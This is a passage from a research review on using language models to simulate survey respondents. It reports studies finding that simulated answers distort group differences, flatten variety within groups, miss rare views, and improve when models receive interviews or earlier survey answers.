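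On some questions about lived experience, such as whether people could access services, the models missed differences between groups that the surveys had found, while on others they exaggerated differences by education, sex, and race or ethnicity. Two models could distort the same group in different ways on the same question. Across all the questions, the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

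Ratto also found that the models' answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. This is a serious failure, because a model can badly misjudge the size of a difference between groups and still beat that baseline. If 55% of group A and 45% of group B say yes, and the groups are the same size, the survey average is 50%, which is off by 5 points for each group. A model that predicted 59% and 41% would nearly double the difference between the groups but would be off by only 4 points for each.

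| Prediction | Group A | Group B | Error for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey average for both | 50% | 50% | 5 points |
| Difference halved | 52.5% | 47.5% | 2.5 points |
| Difference one and a half times too large | 57.5% | 42.5% | 2.5 points |
| Difference three times too large | 65% | 35% | 10 points |
| Difference reversed | 45% | 55% | 10 points |
| Correct difference, but both figures 8 points too high | 63% | 53% | 8 points |

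A model that compressed the difference would still do better than the average, as would one that exaggerated it to less than twice its real size. A model does worse only if it exaggerates more than that, gets the direction wrong, or misjudges how people in general would answer. Compression alone therefore can't explain Ratto's result. Sonnet's median gaps, at 2.3 and 2.5 times the real ones, would be just large enough to make its predictions worse than the average even if it had everything else right.

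The survey firm Verasight found that synthetic respondents understated the differences between political parties in four experiments that copied popular industry methods (Morris, Leff and Enns, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*). The synthetic results were off by 6.6 points overall but by 10 to 14 points for party groups, and each party's answers moved towards an even split. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in showing that synthetic ones fail.

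Errors like these can cancel out in a total. If 85% of one party and 15% of an equally large party support a policy, and a simulation estimates 73% and 27%, it is wrong by 12 points about each party but exactly right about the two combined. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes a similar pattern in the firm's first tests. Results for the whole population came within four points on frequently asked political questions, but errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. Some of the error for very small subgroups probably comes from the human data, since a figure based on 50 real people is often wrong by 7 points or more.

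A model's accuracy also depends on how familiar the question is. One system that Morris and colleagues tested came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Pollsters have published so many results on presidential approval that a model can learn the answer, including how the parties differ, without being able to predict what either party would think about something new. This may also partly explain the early success in predicting presidential votes.

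### Why models both exaggerate and erase

A model can make both kinds of error by giving every member of a group the group's most common answer, even if its estimate of how common each answer is in the group is perfect.

| Question | Real answers: A, B | Real gap | Simulated answers: A, B | Simulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you support the policy? | 60% yes, 40% yes | 20 points | 100% yes, 0% yes | 100 points |
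| Can you see a doctor when you need one? | 90% yes, 70% yes | 20 points | 100% yes, 100% yes | 0 points |

The real gap between the groups is the same on both questions, but the predicted gap is five times as large when the groups' majorities disagree and zero when they agree. When they agree, the predictions also show a nearly universal answer of the kind Pew found, and hide the fact that three times as many people in group B as in group A can't see a doctor. If most people in every group had access to services, this could help explain why the models in Ratto's study erased differences in access.

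Asking for probabilities instead of a single answer only partly solved the problem in Chen and colleagues' experiments. On world values, the larger Llama's median index fell from 0.136 to 0.054 when it gave probabilities. Sonnet's barely changed, from 0.107 to 0.103, and on the American questions it rose from 0.081 to 0.104. Sonnet's errors therefore seem to come partly from learned associations that are too strong, and not only from having to choose one answer. The result for banks also suggests this. "Only some" confidence is probably the most common answer in all seven political groups, so a model that simply chose each group's most common answer would have shown no political difference.

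Results also depend on which groups researchers compare. A model may base its answer on one label in a profile and neglect the others. If it predicts whether someone trusts banks almost entirely from their political views, its answers will differ too much between liberals and conservatives, and may differ too little between rich and poor people who share the same politics. A study that groups the answers by politics would then find exaggeration, while one that groups them by income could find that the model had erased a real difference. Many of the largest exaggerations in the American data involve political views, whereas Ratto grouped people by characteristics such as income, education and work.

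Neither explanation accounts for Verasight's party results. Giving each person their party's majority answer would have pushed Democrats and Republicans towards unanimity rather than an even split, and party is the label a model would be most likely to rely on. One possibility is that the systems gave mixed answers because they lacked information about where the parties stood on unfamiliar questions. A model with only a rough estimate of how much groups differ will tend to predict a typical difference, overestimating small differences and underestimating large ones. That would fit both the nonexistent political divide over banks and the understated divide on questions where the parties are far apart. To test this, researchers would need to plot simulated gaps against real ones for many questions, including some with large real gaps.

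Two researchers can describe the same simulated answers in opposite ways if they use different measures. Suppose two equally large groups of real people give average ratings of 70 and 50, with a standard deviation of 20 within each group. A model simulates the groups with averages of 66 and 54 and a standard deviation of 5 within each. The gap between the averages shrinks from 20 points to 12, but the share of variance that lies between groups rises from 20% to 59% because members of each simulated group vary so little. A researcher comparing averages would report that the model had erased part of the group difference, while one calculating the share would report that it had made group membership almost three times as important.

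## Do models make members of a group too alike and lose unusual views?

In most tests, simulated members of a group agree with one another more than real members do, even when the model exaggerates how far the group differs from others. Models sometimes inflate the views that people associate with a minority group, such as blind people or Black Americans, but they mostly erase views that few members of a group hold, such as an opinion shared by one blind person in ten.

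### How much narrower the answers are

Wang and colleagues compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people in the United States. The study covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability, such as Black women, Generation Z and people with impaired vision. People and models answered open-ended questions, including what it is like to belong to the group and what they thought about political issues such as immigration. For each identity, the researchers collected 100 answers to each question from each model and compared their variety with that of real group members' answers.

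The models' answers were less varied than people's for nearly every identity and on nearly every measure. When the researchers reduced each answer to one of five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three. People categorised their own answers while GPT-3.5 categorised the models', which could account for part of that difference. But measures based directly on the text gave the same result. When answering as non-binary people, the models often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns, as if everyone in the group had the same experience. One real participant described using both he/him and they/them.

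*Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 portrays some groups as more alike than others. The model wrote 52,000 short texts, such as stories and biographies, about American men and women from four racial or ethnic groups. Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations on a measure of similarity in meaning. The difference from White Americans was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans, while the difference between women and men was only about 0.04. Part of the difference for African Americans may arise because the model writes about race more often when prompted with "African American" than with "White American". The study had no human texts for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the model understated the real variety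 within any group.

Newer models still give answers that are too uniform. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, had models predict 10,000 answers to six World Values Survey questions in 12 countries. Each persona described a real respondent in about 60 words, including age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and traditional or secular outlook. For each question in each country, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers. A ratio of 0.5 means the predictions had half the spread of the real answers, or a quarter of the variance.

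| Prediction | Exactly right | Spread compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 48.2% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 51.0% | 0.65 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49.8% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.0% | 0.87 |
| Most common answer to each question | 52.6% | 0 |
| Most common answer in each country | 63.2% | 0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the spread of human answers, but it was the least accurate model in the table and matched the real distributions worse than GPT-4o did. So much of the variation in its answers didn't match how people actually differed.

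### Training that narrows the answers

Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of variety to training, which they say rewards a model for producing likely text and so discourages a wide range of answers. But next-word training rewards probabilities that match real frequencies, so a model can still produce less common views.

Ziaei's results also suggest that the narrowing happens after a model has learned from text. At that point, developers usually train the model on examples of good responses to instructions (instruction tuning). They then often use preference training, in which the model learns from comparisons between better and worse responses. Ziaei tested versions of one model from successive stages of training.

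| Version of the model | Exactly right | Spread, all countries | Spread, five Western countries | Spread, seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on text | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After further training on tasks with checkable answers | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
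| Preference-trained version, trained further on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Instruction tuning halved the spread while barely improving accuracy, and preference training restored a little of the spread. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that one of their four models still gave answers that were too uniform, even though it had learned from example responses with the moralising ones removed.

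The text-only version's wide spread of answers doesn't show that it correctly predicted who disagreed with whom. Ziaei recorded only each model's most likely answer to each prompt, so all of the variation came from differences between prompts. Some of that variation may have been erratic responses to the prompts' wording, since this version also had a larger average error than the later ones.

In other models, preference training does seem to reduce variety. In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tested ten open models by asking them which colours they associated with words and how similar they judged animals or politicians to be. The versions with preference training generally showed as much variety as the versions without it, or less, although some Gemma models were exceptions. Most versions of both kinds showed less variety than people.

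*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reports that after researchers altered models to undo their safety training, variance as a fraction of people's rose from 0.85 to 0.90 in one model but fell from 0.67 to 0.45 in another. The safety training had apparently suppressed some variety in the first model and helped to preserve it in the second.

The effect of training is easiest to see on moral questions. Ziaei included a question on whether a man is justified in beating his wife, answered from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The model trained on survey answers chose 1 for all 1,544 people, and GPT-4o gave equally uniform answers. Real answers in Kenya averaged 3.44, with a standard deviation of 2.95. Developers have good reason to train a model not to condone domestic violence, but a researcher using these simulated answers to study attitudes in Kenya would find no one who accepts it.

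*An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) reports a similar problem on a broader set of questions. On half of them, the model produced arguments for the same side whatever demographic profile it received. The paper attributes this to preference training, which teaches models widely accepted values and may make it harder for them to represent people who reject those values.

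### Choosing the likeliest answer

A predictor that gives each person their most likely answer loses variety, even if it knows exactly how likely each answer is. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* found that the predictions of both language models and ordinary statistical models trained on survey data varied too little. Part of the narrowing therefore comes from predicting individuals from limited information. The loss was severe for questions of personal judgment and small for questions closely tied to party, where a person's profile is more informative.

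Ziaei estimated how much of the narrowing a lack of information about individuals could explain. The best possible single guesses from the personas would keep about 31% of the human spread on average. After training on survey answers, the model kept 70% to 87% in the five Western countries, but only 25% in Kenya, 16% in Ethiopia and 11% in Nigeria. In those three countries, it left out differences between people that their personas should have allowed it to predict, which is erasure in a strict sense.

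Training a model on survey answers doesn't have to make its answers less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that three of the four models tested gave answers that were too uniform at first. After training on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four models came within 10% of the human level of typical variety within a group. Ziaei's result may differ because the most accurate model in that study learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the test recorded only its most likely answer.

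### Low temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how often the software picks a less likely answer. For temperature T, the software raises each answer's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%.

| Temperature | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
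| 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 52% | 28% | 20% |

Setting the temperature below 1 therefore removes variety that the model's probabilities contain. But if the model already gives answer A a probability of 98%, a temperature of 1 restores almost no variety. This seems to be the usual case. When Ziaei raised the temperature from 0 to 1 for the model trained on survey answers, only 3.7% of its answers changed, and the spread rose from 0.50 to 0.51. A smaller model's spread rose from 0.62 to 0.65.

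Low temperature can make a simulation more uniform, but it isn't the main reason these models lack variety. When Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.4, it wrote nonsense, and although its wording was as varied as people's, its range of meanings was still narrower.

### The same prompt for different people

Wang and colleagues gave the models the same instruction 100 times, such as to speak from the perspective of a woman living in America. One hundred real women would differ in age, income, upbringing and politics, but the prompt mentioned none of these. The answers could vary only through random sampling, which adds little variety when a model gives one answer a high probability.

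Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models how likely a traveller was to choose each of 300 American airports, and asked similar questions about restaurants and products. Repeating a prompt soon produced a stable set of predicted favourites, though these often differed between models. Among the Llama models, switching model size changed the predicted tastes more than changing the traveller's description or circumstances did. The study didn't compare the predictions with real travellers' choices, but it suggests that simulated preferences can depend more on the choice of model than on the person described.

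Giving each simulated person a different prompt only partly solves the problem. Murthy and colleagues found that adding unrelated, randomly shuffled text to prompts increased variety more than personas did, but that kind of variety contains no information about people. Ziaei's prompts described each respondent's outlook and religion, yet the predictions for Nigerians still lost almost all of their spread.

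### Views attributed to minority groups

Models can also attribute the wrong views to a group's members. Wang and colleagues argue that this happens because people seldom say who they are when they write online. Phrases such as "a blind person" often come from sighted people writing about blind people. A model prompted with an identity may therefore reproduce what other people write about the group instead of what its members write.

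To test this, the researchers also had people imitate groups they didn't belong to. They then used six measures of similarity to check whether each model's answers were closer to the imitations or to what real members had written. The table shows in how many comparisons, across all four models, the model's answers were significantly closer to the imitations. It includes only results that the paper highlights.

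| Identity given to the model | What it is like to belong to the group | Political opinions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |
| Member of Generation Z | – | 27 of 48 |
| Woman | – | 26 of 48 |

The six measures overlap, so these 24 or 48 tests are not independent. White people may appear in the table because they seldom mention their own race, so other people write much of the text that does mention it. Models showed no such tendency when judging whether a message was offensive.

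When models answer as a member of a group, they often exaggerate how much that identity affects the person's views. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about being unable to see the crowds at the border. Opinions on immigration among people with impaired vision presumably depend on much the same things as everyone else's.

An experiment with names supports the authorship explanation. Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, which are more likely than the labels to appear beside text that someone in the group wrote. The models' answers often moved closer to what Black participants had written, though not for every model. Names made less difference for White men and women.

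Models also erase disagreement within many of these groups. In Ziaei's results, the text-only model gave equally varied answers for Western and other countries, and the difference in variety appeared with instruction tuning. It also appeared in every other instruction-tuned model except those in the Qwen family. All the prompts were in English, but many of the real respondents had answered in other languages, so the study can't separate the effects of language and country.

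Sometimes a stated identity has hardly any effect on a model's answers. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing a persona's entire demographic identity changed a model's answers by less than 2% of their error, with race among the weakest attributes. Chen and colleagues found nearly the opposite with other surveys, where models exaggerated group differences. So a model may caricature an identity in one setting and ignore it in another.

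### Views that few people hold

Simulations tend to leave out views that only a small share of every group holds, because a model that gives everyone their group's most likely answer never produces those views. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) found that even moderately common options could almost disappear, while the most salient ones came up far too often. People estimating public opinion usually make the opposite mistake and overestimate the size of small groups.

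A simulation can match the percentage of people who give each answer and still lose unusual people, because someone may be unusual only in how they combine common answers. A person who attends church every week, supports abortion rights and distrusts both parties may be giving three fairly common answers that few people give together. Researchers have to compare whole sets of answers to check whether a simulation includes such people.

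Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, developed a measure for this, which they call the respondent coverage gap. They treat each person as a list of answers to 100 questions. The distance between two people is the average difference between their answers, so on yes-or-no questions it is simply the share of questions on which they disagree. For each real person, the researchers find the nearest simulated person and the nearest other real person. They then calculate:

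respondent coverage gap = D(real to simulated) ÷ D(real to other real)

D is the distance within which 95% of people have their nearest match. A coverage gap of 1 means the simulated people cover the real ones as well as another sample of real people would. Suppose 95% of real people have another real person who disagrees with them on at most 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions. With a coverage gap of 1.27, 95% of real people would have a simulated person who disagrees with them on at most about 38. Using the 95th percentile instead of the largest distance keeps a few outliers from determining the result.

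A large gap can arise because the simulated people are all too typical, or because they have combinations of answers that no real person has. To tell these apart, Kumagae and Kaneko also measure distances in the other direction:

off-support ratio = D(simulated to real) ÷ D(real to other real)

If the coverage gap is above 1 and the off-support ratio is below 1, the simulated people resemble some real people but miss others. An off-support ratio above 1 means some simulated people are unlike anyone in the real sample.

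The researchers tested six models on Americans' answers to the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. They divided people into hundreds of overlapping groups by up to eight attributes, such as age and sex, and simulated 100 people for each group. The models answered one question at a time and saw up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers. The researchers also compared the models with three statistical methods.

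| Source of the simulated people | Coverage gap, values survey | Off-support ratio, values survey | Coverage gap, election survey | Off-support ratio, election survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 0.84 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.35 | 1.21 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.35 | 1.14 |
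| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.85 |
| Each answer drawn independently at its real rate | 1.16 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Two types of person, each with its own answer rates | 1.11 | 0.96 | 1.14 | 0.95 |
| Real rates plus correlations between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every model covered real people less well than a method that draws each answer separately, ignoring how a person's answers fit together. The statistical methods had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same people used in the test. When the researchers corrected each model's answers to match the real rates for every question, the coverage gap fell to between 1.13 and 1.15 on the values survey and between 1.18 and 1.23 on the election survey. The models therefore got both the answer rates and the combinations of answers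 wrong.

Llama, Gemma and Gemini Flash-Lite left out unusual people in both surveys, because their simulated people clustered around a limited range of real ones. On the election survey, the other three models also produced people whose combinations of answers were far from anyone's in the real sample. The coverage gap was similar for both kinds of failure, so it could not distinguish them on its own.

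Simulating more people narrowed the gap only slowly. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, the three models tested at that size still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the values survey, while drawing answers independently reduced the gap to 1.00. Extending the trend suggests that the models would need roughly 500,000 to 700,000 simulated people to cover 100 real people as closely as another 100 real people do.

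Raising the temperature barely changed the coverage gap but increased the off-support ratio, so the extra randomness produced more implausible people without adding many of the missing ones. Two more capable models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly had smaller coverage gaps than their cheaper counterparts. However, their simulated people stayed closer to typical ones, and more reasoning had the same effect on the two models for which the researchers varied it. More capable models therefore don't necessarily leave out fewer unusual people.

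### Predicting people with unusual answers

The coverage gap doesn't link a simulated person to a particular real one. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, did make this link, using 500 members of a Dutch survey panel for each of two tasks. They gave three models each person's background, usually with information from earlier survey answers, and had them predict later answers. To identify people with unusual views, they scored every real answer:

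answer rarity = 1 − share of respondents who gave the same answer

An answer that 80% of people gave has a rarity of 0.2, and one that 5% gave has a rarity of 0.95. The researchers sorted people into five groups by the average rarity of their answers. They also sorted questions by how divided the real answers were.

In the best-performing setup, accuracy was highest for people who gave common answers to questions on which most people agreed. Their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed answers and false predictions, was about 0.75. Accuracy fell as questions became more divisive and as people's answers became rarer.

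Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a predictor that gives everyone the most common answer will always do best for people who usually give it. The study did not include that baseline, so it shows that models are less accurate for people with unusual answers, but not that they do worse for them than this simple rule would. The models' predictions also had less variance than the real answers, with less than 70% of the human variance on the panel's regular questions, so the models did understate the differences between people.

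Accuracy hardly differed between men and women, age groups or people at different household stages. On the panel's regular questions, each group's accuracy was on average within about 2% of the overall figure. Comparing accuracy across these groups would therefore not have revealed that the predictions were much worse for people with rare answers. The researchers did not compare ethnic groups, so the result doesn't show whether accuracy differed between them.

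The same problem occurred in Di Cursi and colleagues' personality study, but the average error didn't show it. GPT-4 answered a personality test based on the posts of 125 Facebook users, and in one version of the test its average error for openness to experience was 0.50 on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Users, by openness | GPT-4's average error |
|---|---|
| Highest quarter | about 0.2 |
| Middle half | about 0.4 |
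| Lowest quarter | about 1.1 |

Half of these users scored at least 4.25, so a model that rated everyone as very open would do well on average. But it would be badly wrong about the least open users, who were unusual in this sample.

GPT-4 did better when the researchers gave it people's actual trait scores instead of their posts. With the scores, it gave suitable answers for people at both extremes of extraversion and neuroticism, though less reliably for the other traits. It had much more trouble working out from posts how a person was unusual. The three smaller models often stayed close to average answers even with the scores. All four models are now old.

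### People who disagree with their group

Someone can hold a view that is common in the whole population but rare in their own group, such as a liberal who wants higher military spending. Accurate information about the group can then make a model's prediction worse, so information about the person has to override it.

According to *The Personality Trap* (2026), earlier research found that models can struggle to write as people whose traits rarely occur together in survey data. The paper suggests that extreme personality traits may have a similar effect and make stereotypes more prominent in what the models write.

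*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) tests models on American survey respondents whose answers sometimes conflict with what their backgrounds suggest. One of its hypothetical examples is a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal out of concern for the power grid's reliability. The researchers gave three small models first-person descriptions of the respondents and had them answer questions on seven topics. With ordinary prompts, the models chose the right answer 27% to 29% of the time on average. All three scored 13.8% on politics, which would happen if each gave every respondent the same answers.

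The main results don't report accuracy separately for respondents whose views fit their backgrounds and those whose views didn't. With ordinary prompts, the models' text was about equally varied for both kinds of respondent, and in both cases it shared very little wording with the reference answers. Neither measure shows whether the model expressed the unexpected opinion. For example, a liberal persona could give a fluent and varied argument for cutting the military budget when the real person wanted to increase it.

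## How much does a model gain from detailed information about the person?

A model given only a person's demographic labels predicts that person's answers barely better than guessing the most common answer would. An interview or a long record of survey answers can help much more, although the gain depends heavily on what the model is predicting.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Park and colleagues, who first released their study in 2024 with simulations built on GPT-4o and have since rebuilt them with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They had 1,052 American adults each talk for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which followed a script about people's lives and opinions and improvised follow-up questions based on their answers. Participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five psychology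 experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The researchers simulated each person five times, giving the model different information each time: demographic labels, a short paragraph the person had written about themselves, their survey answers, their interview, or the survey answers and interview together. They always withheld the answer the model had to predict. They also dropped 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, which left 150.

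| Basis of the prediction | Exactly right | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 0% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 2% |
| Demographic labels | 60.4% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The last column shows how far each prediction gets from the accuracy of guessing the most common answer towards retest agreement. With both sources, the model covers two-thirds of that distance. The 2024 version became known for scoring 85%, which was its accuracy divided by retest agreement. The combined simulation now scores 92% on that more flattering measure.

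Demographic simulations usually do no better than a simple table of real answers, but the combined simulation does as well as a much stronger statistical model. Park and colleagues trained a conventional model (gradient-boosted decision trees) on the participants' demographics and survey answers, including other participants' answers to the question being predicted. It was right 72.6% of the time. In the combined simulation, Claude matched that accuracy without seeing anyone's answers to the question. This matters for new questions, which nobody has answered yet.

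Training a language model on other participants' answers raised accuracy further. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, improved from 69.0% to 75.2% after training when it was also given the person's interviews and surveys. The trained model reached only 62.2% with demographic labels alone, so training did not make up for the missing information about the person.

### What the model learns from an interview

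The 150 questions cover both opinions and facts, such as whether someone has a supervisor at work. Facts are easier to pick up from an interview. The next table uses Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Predicting the same answer for everyone scores 0, and perfect agreement scores 1.

| Questions about | Demographic labels | Interview | Survey answers | Both | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
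| Political attitudes and voting | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Social and moral attitudes | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Self-descriptions, such as health and class | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Facts and behaviours | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

The first two rows are the most relevant to predicting preferences. In those rows, the interview alone predicts people's answers about half as well as their own second answers do, and answers to other attitude questions are more useful than the two-hour interview.

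Park and colleagues report that the interview contains the answer to about one scored question in ten, and some basis for inferring the answer to about another four in ten. For example, if someone mentions being enrolled in school full time, the model can infer that they probably have no workplace supervisor. The interview contains little relevant information for the remaining questions, which are roughly half of the total.

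Much of the benefit remains when the model sees far less of the interview. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each interview's questions and answers, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%, and the model kept about three-quarters of the interview's advantage over demographic labels. The remaining fifth still came from all parts of the conversation, so a 24-minute interview about one topic might do worse. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries kept 91% of the advantage, so the model relied mostly on what people said and very little on how they said it.

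Five of the paper's eleven authors have founded or taken a stake in companies that build AI simulations of people. They collected the data and did the first analyses before those companies existed, but revised the study afterwards.

### Personality and economic games

For personality, the model predicted each person's scores on five traits, such as extraversion, from 1 to 5. When it was given only demographics, its average error was 0.65 points, the same as from predicting the sample average for everyone. The average correlation between predicted and real scores over each person's five traits was 0.73, but this kind of correlation can be high without any knowledge of the individual. With both the interview and the survey answers, the correlation rose to 0.86 and the error fell to 0.47. People's own scores differed by 0.30 when they were measured a second time, so the richer information again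 achieved about half of the possible reduction in error.

The model identified which of a person's traits were high and which were low about equally well from the interview and from the survey answers. From the interview alone, however, it exaggerated the differences between high and low traits by about 10% and more often misjudged the person's overall level. Its average error was 0.57 from the interview, compared with 0.49 from the survey answers.

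Richer information did not help in the economic games, which measure how people divide money, trust a stranger with it, contribute to a shared pot, and cooperate with or betray another player. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 with demographic labels and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. When people played the games a second time, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21 on average.

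One reason may be that making the simulated population more realistic can make guesses about individuals less accurate. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player chooses whether to cooperate with or betray the other, 64% of people cooperated. The demographic simulation had 98% of them cooperate, and the combined one had 70%, which is much closer. But if the interviews and surveys did not help predict who would betray the other player, predicting cooperation for 98% would be wrong about 37% of the time, and predicting it for 70% would be wrong about 44% of the time. That difference alone would raise the average error over the five games by 0.016, close to the observed increase.

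In other games, the full record changed the model's choices only slightly. Without any information about the player, the model contributed half of its money to the shared pot. With the full record, it contributed 56% on average, while real people contributed 74%. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

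### Eight distortions

Park and colleagues also compared the simulated people as a group with the real people, using eight problems reported in earlier research. The last column of the table shows how much of the difference between demographic simulations and real people disappeared when the model had both the interview and survey answers.

| Distortion | Measure | Demographic labels | Interview and survey | Real people | Share of the gap closed |
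|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased averages | Error in a question's average, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Compressed variation | Spread compared with people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distorted distributions | Average shift needed to match real answers, in answer options | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Over-correlated answers | Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
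| Attitudes on one dimension | Share of all variation along the main dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% | 64% |
| Ideological sorting | Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Inflated experimental effects | Simulated effect divided by the real one | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Hyper-rationality | Excess towards the choices that earn the most money | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

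For hyper-rationality, the figure for real people comes from their second round of games. The median reduction over all eight was 53.5%.

Ideological sorting is the most direct sign of caricature here. Ideology explains about 7% of the variation in an attitude among real people (a correlation of 0.26), but about a third among simulated people when the model has the less detailed record (0.57). With the richer record, it explains about 14% (0.38), which is still about twice the figure for real people.

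Some of the remaining difference from people's answers would arise with any predictor that makes single best guesses. The decision trees' predictions had 0.85 times the spread of people's answers, almost the same as the combined simulation's. Correlations between answers were 1.45 times as strong as people's for the decision trees and 1.74 times as strong for the combined simulation, so the language model added some excess correlation of its own.

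Claude Opus 5.5, the more capable model, was about four percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o on the survey, but its demographic simulations were less varied, with only 0.70 of the human spread compared with 0.94 for GPT-4o. Adding the interview and survey answers did not increase variety with GPT-4o, because its demographic simulations already had nearly the human spread. The 57% improvement in the table is partly a result of how uniform Claude Opus 5.5's demographic predictions were to begin with.

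Richer records also didn't stop the model from producing group differences that the participants didn't show. The researchers checked whether the five psychology experiments affected some groups differently from others, such as men and women or liberals and conservatives. Of 30 such comparisons, two showed a reliable difference among real people, about as many as chance would produce. The combined simulation showed 12, and 11 of them did not appear among the participants, though the estimates from the participants' data were uncertain enough that a few of these differences could be real. The demographic simulation also showed 12, so the additional information had not made the differences rarer, although it did make them smaller.

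### The person, the generic answer and the stereotype

Park and colleagues also ran two tests of whether a simulation's answers follow the particular person or something more general.

They got a generic answer by prompting the model with no information about the person. They then counted how often each simulation's answers matched the generic answer and how often they matched the real person's. To test for stereotyping, they replaced the generic answer with the demographic simulation's prediction for someone of the same age, gender, race, ideology and party. A positive number in the table means that the simulation agreed with the person more often than with the generic or demographic answer.

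| Information about the person | Person compared with generic answer | Person compared with demographic prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Short self-description | −20 points | −16 points |
| Demographic labels | −14 points | – |
| Survey answers | +3 points | −2 points |
| Interview | +4 points | −3 points |
| Interview and survey answers | +10 points | +4 points |
| The person, two weeks later | +23 points | +19 points |

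With demographic labels, the model's answers matched the generic answer more often (75%) than the real person's answer (61%). With the interview and survey answers, they matched the person's answer more often (73%) than the generic one (64%). The model still gave the generic answer more often than the real people did, since their second answers matched it about 57% of the time.

The simulation needed both the interview and the survey answers to reverse the stereotyping, so that it matched the person more often than it matched the demographic prediction. With either source alone, it matched the demographic prediction 72% of the time and the person 69% of the time. With both, it matched the demographic prediction 69% of the time and the person 73% of the time. When the simulation with both sources departed from the demographic prediction, it gave the person's real answer 64% of the time, so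 most of its departures were improvements.

Both tests put the simulations at a disadvantage. People change some of their answers within two weeks, and no simulation can match that variation, while two simulations from the same model share its tendencies and vary little. The interview simulation gave the same answer 96% of the time when the researchers ran it twice. When they counted only the answers that people gave both times, even simulations based on the interview alone or the survey answers alone agreed slightly more with the person than with the demographic prediction. The combined simulation's advantage grew to 7.6 points.

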